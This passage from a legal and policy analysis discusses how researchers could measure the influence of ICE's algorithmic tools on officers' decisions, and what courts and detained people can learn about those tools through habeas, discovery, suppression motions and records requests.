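To study the selection effect, the log would also need to include people the tool did not list. The agency could mix 50 of them, chosen at random, into an officer's next batch without telling her which ones they were. If she approved 40% of the people the tool listed and 38% of the others, the tool would be adding little to the quality of her choices. It would still largely determine who faced arrest, because she would normally see only the people on its list.

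### Reasons recorded before the output appears

An officer could also write down a provisional decision and her reasons before seeing the tool's output, and confirm or change the decision afterwards. Suppose she does this for 200 custody decisions. She first decides to release 30 people and detain 170. After seeing the tool's recommendations, she detains 12 of the 30 and releases 2 of the 170.

Releases fell by ten, from 30 to 20, but the recommendations changed 14 decisions. The records would identify all 14 people, which a comparison of release rates cannot do. They would also include reasons for decisions that agreed with the tool, whereas in IPIC's records officials explain only why they rejected a recommendation.

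This method can reduce deference as well as measure it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. But people preferred designs that did not require this, and officers with heavy caseloads would probably object too. Some officers might write a careless first answer because they knew a recommendation was coming, which would make the tool seem more influential than it was. Others might stick to their first answer to avoid looking indecisive, which would make it seem less influential.

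An officer's provisional decisions can reveal little about the selection effect, because she can't record a view about someone she has never heard of. But before opening an address tool, she could record where she would look for a particular man.

### Randomly withheld outputs

The most convincing test would be to withhold some outputs at random, as Dane County did. To detect a fall in releases from 10% to 5%, a trial of custody decisions would need about 430 cases with the recommendation and 430 without, assuming the usual statistical standards and independent decisions. ICE once ran the Risk Classification Assessment on at least 350,000 people a year, and at that rate it would reach 860 cases in about a day. The trial would need more cases if a few officers handled most of them.

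To measure a selection effect, ICE would have to withhold some names from officers. It could randomly remove a tenth of the people a tool identifies before officers see the list, then compare arrest rates between those removed and those left on it, as in the skip tracing example. The comparison might overstate how much the tool raised total arrests, because without the list officers would have spent some of their time arresting other people.

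ICE could exclude people with serious criminal records from the trial, since it would probably object to ignoring a lead on a dangerous person for the sake of an experiment. It could also use Lee and colleagues' design and randomly choose between two equally accurate versions of a tool, so that officers always had an output. But this would measure only the effect of seeing one version instead of the other, not the effect of having the tool.

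Officers also learn from the tools they use. After seeing a thousand scores, an officer might guess the next one and act on her guess when the score is missing. Comparing her cases with and without scores would then understate the tool's influence. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) discusses how to design experiments for people who see an algorithm's output repeatedly. One solution is to introduce a tool in randomly chosen offices first and compare them with offices that have never had it.

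### Sudden changes and outages

If an agency will not run a trial, researchers can study the effect of a sudden change in a tool, as Hausman did with the 2017 update to the Risk Classification Assessment. The retirement of the Hurricane Score may allow a similar study. If ICE disclosed the exact date, researchers could check whether officers then put fewer people, or different people, on ankle monitors. The result would be harder to interpret if ICE changed its supervision or detention policy at the same time.

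An unplanned outage avoids much of that problem, because nobody schedules it to coincide with a new policy. Suppose the servers behind a face-matching app fail for a day. If officers in the same cities make as many arrests as usual, the app was probably not prompting many of them. If arrests fall that day and do not rise above normal afterwards, it probably was. If an address tool failed instead, arrests might fall and then rise above normal when it returned, which would suggest that officers had waited a day to arrest people they could not find without it.

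## What courts and detained people can find out

ICE could run any of those tests itself. The people it arrests and the judges who hear their cases have to rely on records the government provides, few of which mention software.

### What the arrest papers contain

Four documents usually follow an immigration arrest:

| Document | What it contains | Would it name a tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative warrant | The person's name and the grounds for believing that ICE can deport them | The standard form has a box for biometric identification plus a database check, but doesn't ask which system |
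| Notice to Appear (the charging document) | The facts that ICE alleges and the legal charges | No |
| Form I-213 (the arrest report) | Personal details, immigration history and a narrative | Only if the officer chooses to |
| Notice of custody determination | Whether ICE will detain the person, release them or set a bond | No, not even the Risk Classification Assessment's recommendation |

ICE's lawyers often file the I-213 in immigration court to prove that someone is a noncitizen. A person who agrees to leave the country before the lawyers file it may never see it.

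A judge can require agents to record more about their stops and arrests. In April 2025, Judge Jennifer Thurston issued an injunction against the Border Patrol in California's Central Valley. It required agents to record the "particularized, narrative facts" supporting every warrantless stop or arrest of a noncitizen, according to a later decision by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2026). An agent who stopped a car because of a plate lookup should therefore have mentioned the lookup.

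That July, agents arrested 12 people, including a U.S. citizen, at a Home Depot in Sacramento and filled in nearly identical I-213 forms, according to The Standing's *Judge finds Border Patrol defied her injunction with boilerplate forms* (2026). Judge Thurston ordered the agents to write signed, individual reports. Her injunction was on hold by September 2026, according to Bennett and Barajas's *For Central Valley farmworkers, a court order brought calm* (2026).

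### Habeas petitions

Someone who wants to know more than the arrest papers reveal has five main routes:

| Route | What it can reveal | Usual time | If ICE releases the person | If ICE deports the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habeas petition | The government's reason for the detention, and occasionally officers' testimony | Days to months | Usually ends | Usually ends |
| Class action | Messages, search records and testimony | Years | Can continue for others | Can continue for others |
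| Motion to suppress evidence in immigration court | How officers got their evidence, if the judge makes the government explain | Months in detention, often years outside it | Continues | Usually ends |
| Freedom of Information Act request | The person's file, manuals and policies | 20 working days by law, often much longer | Continues | Continues |
| Privacy Act request | The person's own records, with a right to seek corrections | Often months | Continues | A permanent resident loses the right along with that status |

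A habeas petition is the fastest way to get a case before a judge. The statute gives the government three days to answer, or up to 20 for good cause, although judges often allow more. But the government only has to justify the detention, which it can do without explaining how officers found the person. Lawyers also need the judge's permission for discovery, which makes the other side hand over evidence. Few get as much as M-J-M-A-'s lawyers did in Oregon, where Kasubhai ordered the officers to testify.

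A Texas case shows that a petition may not need to contain much. Habeas Dockets' *Perez Hernandez v. Bondi* lists attachments including an I-213, a Notice to Appear and an immigration court's bond order, all of which a detained person can already get. The case ended in less than three months.

Where a person is held also affects which court hears their case. When the Ninth Circuit suspended part of Judge Sykes's ruling on mandatory detention, it noted that people could still file for habeas where ICE was holding them. ICE can move someone to another state within hours, as it did with M-J-M-A- on the day her lawyers filed. If the lawyers file before the move, the original court generally keeps the case.

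Judges also have limited time to investigate. CBS News' *Judge who held government lawyer in contempt blasts DOJ's handling* describes an "unprecedented flood" of petitions from detainees. A judge who can order a release because ICE failed to hold a bond hearing has little reason to spend time investigating how an address reached an officer's phone.

### Eight hundred phones in Los Angeles

The lawsuit that led to the 2026 contempt order began as a habeas petition. Three detained men filed it on June 20, 2025, and four days later the court put off setting deadlines for written arguments while they sought bond hearings, according to Habeas Dockets' *Pedro Vasquez Perdomo v. Kristi Noem*. If they had been released on bond and not pursued the case further, it might have ended without discovery. Instead, they expanded it in July into a proposed class action with two more individuals and four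 organizations.

In *Pedro Vasquez Perdomo et al v. Kristi Noem et al* (2025), Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued an order on street stops that the Supreme Court later suspended. The government asked her to pause the whole case during its appeal. She refused in October 2025, and the plaintiffs pressed for agents' messages.

DHS told the court that December that agents did not text on their mobile phones for work. Five people then testified that they had used their personal phones for work, according to NOTUS's *Federal Judge Holds DHS in Contempt Over Immigration Agents' Text Records*. On January 16, 2026, the court ordered the government to make complete digital copies (forensic images) of any phone an agent used at 15 operations, and to search them for relevant material. In April DHS argued that it did not control agents'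 personal phones, but a magistrate judge rejected that argument in July.

Law & Crime's *'Noncompliance is intentional'* reports that DHS had not imaged any personal phones by June 29. Frimpong held the department in civil contempt in an order dated July 28, which became public in August. She found that it had acted "intentionally and not in good faith" and fined it $500 a day until it complied. It must also pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for getting the records.

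CalMatters (2026) reports that the order covers more than 800 agents. DHS was imaging government-issued phones at a rate of three every two weeks. The plaintiffs said finishing at that rate would take nearly four years, which implies about 300 phones. Imaging 800 phones would take more than ten years. The fine comes to $182,500 a year, which puts little financial pressure on a federal department.

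The plaintiffs expect the phones to contain evidence of racial profiling. In texts already in the court record, agents shared locations where Latino workers gather and worried that they might have violated a court order. The accounts of the contempt order don't mention ELITE, Mobile Fortify or any other automated tool.

The phones could still help show whether tools influenced these operations. In Oregon, agents called an apartment complex "target rich" in a message thread. Messages in Los Angeles might include a screenshot of a map or a license plate search result sent shortly before a stop. If messages showed that agents chose a car wash because a colleague had seen Latino workers there, that would be evidence that no software was involved. But the government has to hand over only what the plaintiffs requested, and records of searches may be on ICE's or a contractor's servers rather than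 on the phones.

On August 11, after the contempt order, the government offered to have agents search their own phones under a revised process, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym questioned whether that could replace imaging the phones (Daily Journal, *Judge skeptical of immigration agents' cellphone self-collection*, 2026). A week later she ordered tests of competing methods for searching Border Patrol records (Daily Journal, *Test searches ordered in immigration enforcement discovery dispute*, 2026).

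Discovery can move faster when the government is prosecuting someone. In a criminal case involving Carlos Jimenez, the U.S. District Court in Los Angeles gave the government seven days to produce agents' communications about the incident from work and personal phones. It warned that sanctions could include "adverse instructions", which would allow jurors to hold missing evidence against the government. Missing evidence can prevent a conviction, whereas delay in Vasquez Perdomo mostly hurts the plaintiffs.

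Courts can also tightly limit discovery in class actions. In Escobar Molina, the Washington, D.C., case about warrantless arrests, the U.S. District Court (2026) allowed the plaintiffs up to ten written questions and five depositions, or interviews under oath. Lawyers with ten questions will use them to learn what they need to win, which in that case is how officers assess the likelihood of escape. Plaintiffs can win on that ground without learning anything about software. LAist's *Judge* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Los Angeles judge found that agents had probably violated the Constitution by failing to assess flight risk before warrantless arrests.

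### Suppressing evidence in immigration court

In a criminal trial, a defendant can ask the judge to exclude evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search or arrest. The defense often learns how police found the defendant at the hearing on that request.

In INS v. Lopez-Mendoza (1984), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this exclusionary rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings. The majority reasoned that the hearings are civil, that so few people contested their arrests that excluding evidence would do little to deter officers, and that the immigration service had its own rules against misconduct. The Court also held that an unlawful arrest does not make a person's identity inadmissible.

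Four of the five justices in the majority said the case did not involve "egregious" violations, and that their view might change if violations became widespread. Because the four dissenters would have applied the exclusionary rule anyway, many lower courts now allow suppression for egregious violations, such as a stop based only on race. Immigration judges can also exclude evidence if officers broke certain regulations meant to protect the person.

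Using these exceptions to learn about a tool is hard because the person first has to present specific facts, usually in a sworn statement and testimony, that would justify suppression if true. The government has to explain how it got its evidence only after the person has done this. A woman can swear that an officer grabbed her arm or pointed a phone at her face, but she can't know what appeared on the screen, and she needs evidence about the search to get the hearing that might reveal it.

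A detained person who wins a motion to suppress evidence may still be deported. Suppose an unlawful face scan gives an officer her name, and the name leads to an old immigration file. Several courts have let the government use such a file because it existed before the arrest. The judge could exclude her statements to officers and still order her deportation based on the file.

### Asking for the file

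Anyone, including a person ICE has already deported, can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. A useful request would ask for more than the immigration file, such as logs of who opened the person's ELITE dossier in the week before the arrest. But the requester has to know that ELITE exists, and the agency can withhold records that would reveal law enforcement techniques. Getting an answer may take a lawsuit, as the researchers who sought the Risk Classification Assessment's rules found.

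The Privacy Act gives people a right to see and correct records about themselves, and in some cases to learn who has received them. It covers only U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it excludes visa holders and people without lawful status. A separate law extends some of its rights to citizens of certain foreign countries, mainly for records their governments shared. Agencies can also exempt law enforcement databases from many of the Act's requirements.

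This limits the protection that the Privacy Act's computer matching rules on advance notice might otherwise offer people listed in ELITE, because those rules use the Act's definition of who is protected. Even if ELITE falls under the rules, they could help a citizen it wrongly lists but not most of the people ICE is looking for. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people ICE finds through ELITE can meaningfully challenge the basis for their arrest.

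### Secrecy and protective orders

The government has legitimate reasons to keep some of this information secret. People who knew which records raised an address score could avoid creating them. Releasing officers' names could expose them to threats, and the details of a tip could identify the person who sent it. Courts call the protection of such information from disclosure the law enforcement privilege, although judges in the Ninth Circuit disagree about whether it exists there.

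These reasons for secrecy are stronger for a tool's general rules than for what it displayed about one person on one day. CBP had to defend withholding information about specific people in Kariye v. Noem, a case about airport screening. Three Muslim U.S. citizens sued in 2022 because officers kept pulling them aside after trips abroad. CBP handed over records of the stops but blacked out material including referral codes and the names of referring officers. A CBP official argued that revealing why officers refer travelers for extra screening "could enable individuals to thwart CBP's efforts".

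Magistrate Judge Pedro Castillo of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected that argument in his *Memorandum Decision and Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion to Compel* (2026), because the official had explained how the database works in general but not why releasing these particular records would do harm. He added that even if the privilege applied, the plaintiffs' need would have outweighed it, because the records were "the heart of this lawsuit". An earlier information request had produced only a small portion of them.

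Castillo accepted that the records were sensitive, so he ordered CBP to release them only to the lawyers, under a protective order. The usual reply to the argument for secrecy is that a court can examine a method without publishing it. The government can answer that lawyers sometimes leak. Cooley LLP's *Pls’ Reply ISO Motion to Compel re Law Enforcement Privilege* (2025), the plaintiffs' brief, acknowledges an earlier case in which more than 50 lawyers had access, something leaked, and the court then let the government withhold material. That leak is a stronger reason to limit access to three lawyers than to deny it entirely.

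A court order that lets only lawyers see a tool's records makes errors in them harder to find. If ELITE listed a man at his cousin's apartment, he would spot the mistake if he saw the entry, but his lawyer could not show it to him. The order in Kariye also came four years after the lawsuit began. The plaintiffs could wait that long because they were citizens, and the government could not deport them.

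### How far the Kentucky ruling reaches

On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in Osorio v. Kilmer that police cannot arrest someone based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that the person committed a crime (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He says the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied solely on a face match, although department policy treated matches only as leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

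Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit or give Kilmer immunity at this stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Kilmer did. It also doesn't bind other courts.

Meredith's central idea could still apply to immigration arrests, which also require probable cause. Suppose Mobile Fortify matches a woman on the street to Ana, who has a removal order. The order doesn't corroborate the match, because it shows only that ICE can deport Ana, not that the woman is Ana. Under Meredith's reasoning, the officer would need something else that connects the woman to Ana's record, such as a document with Ana's name.

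The government could object that probable cause does not require certainty, or even a probability above 50%. In the earlier example where officers scanned mostly people outside the gallery, 57% of matches were correct, which might be enough if probable cause were only a matter of numbers. The best reply is that nobody has published the app's error rate in street use, so an officer cannot know whether a match is 57% or 5% likely to be right.

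Other differences make the ruling harder to use against ICE:

- Officers rarely cite a match alone. The agent in Woodburn also cited M-J-M-A-'s language and companions. A court might find those facts too weak, but it would have to consider them.
- Meredith found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. ICE officers get their warrants from colleagues, so there may be no application to a judge that a lawyer can later examine for omissions.
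- Osorio is suing a local detective. The Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue federal officers personally for constitutional violations, so someone ICE wrongly arrested would usually have to seek money from the government under a different law. Local police who make immigration arrests under 287(g) agreements count as federal officers for this purpose.

### When a later ground replaces the match

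Suppose a face search wrongly identifies a man as someone with a removal order, and officers arrest him. At booking, his fingerprints identify him correctly as a visitor who overstayed his visa. ICE issues a warrant and a Notice to Appear for the overstay. The habeas judge has to decide whether ICE can lawfully hold him now, and the immigration judge has to decide whether he overstayed. If he gets a bond hearing, it will concern danger and flight risk. No judge has to examine the face match in any of these proceedings, and an officer who completes the I-213 after booking might not mention it.

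This is reasonable because, if the man did overstay, the law allows ICE to seek his deportation however officers found him. Courts have long held that an unlawful arrest does not by itself cancel a valid case. ICE could also release him and lawfully arrest him again the next day.

But court cases reveal little about how often tools go wrong. If the fingerprints had shown that the man was a citizen, ICE would probably have released him, which would usually have ended a habeas case.

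A court can rule for a detained person without resolving how officers chose whom to stop. Judge Aiken's ruling for the Guatemalan woman from the Woodburn operation depended on the age of her removal order, not on how officers chose the van she was riding in.
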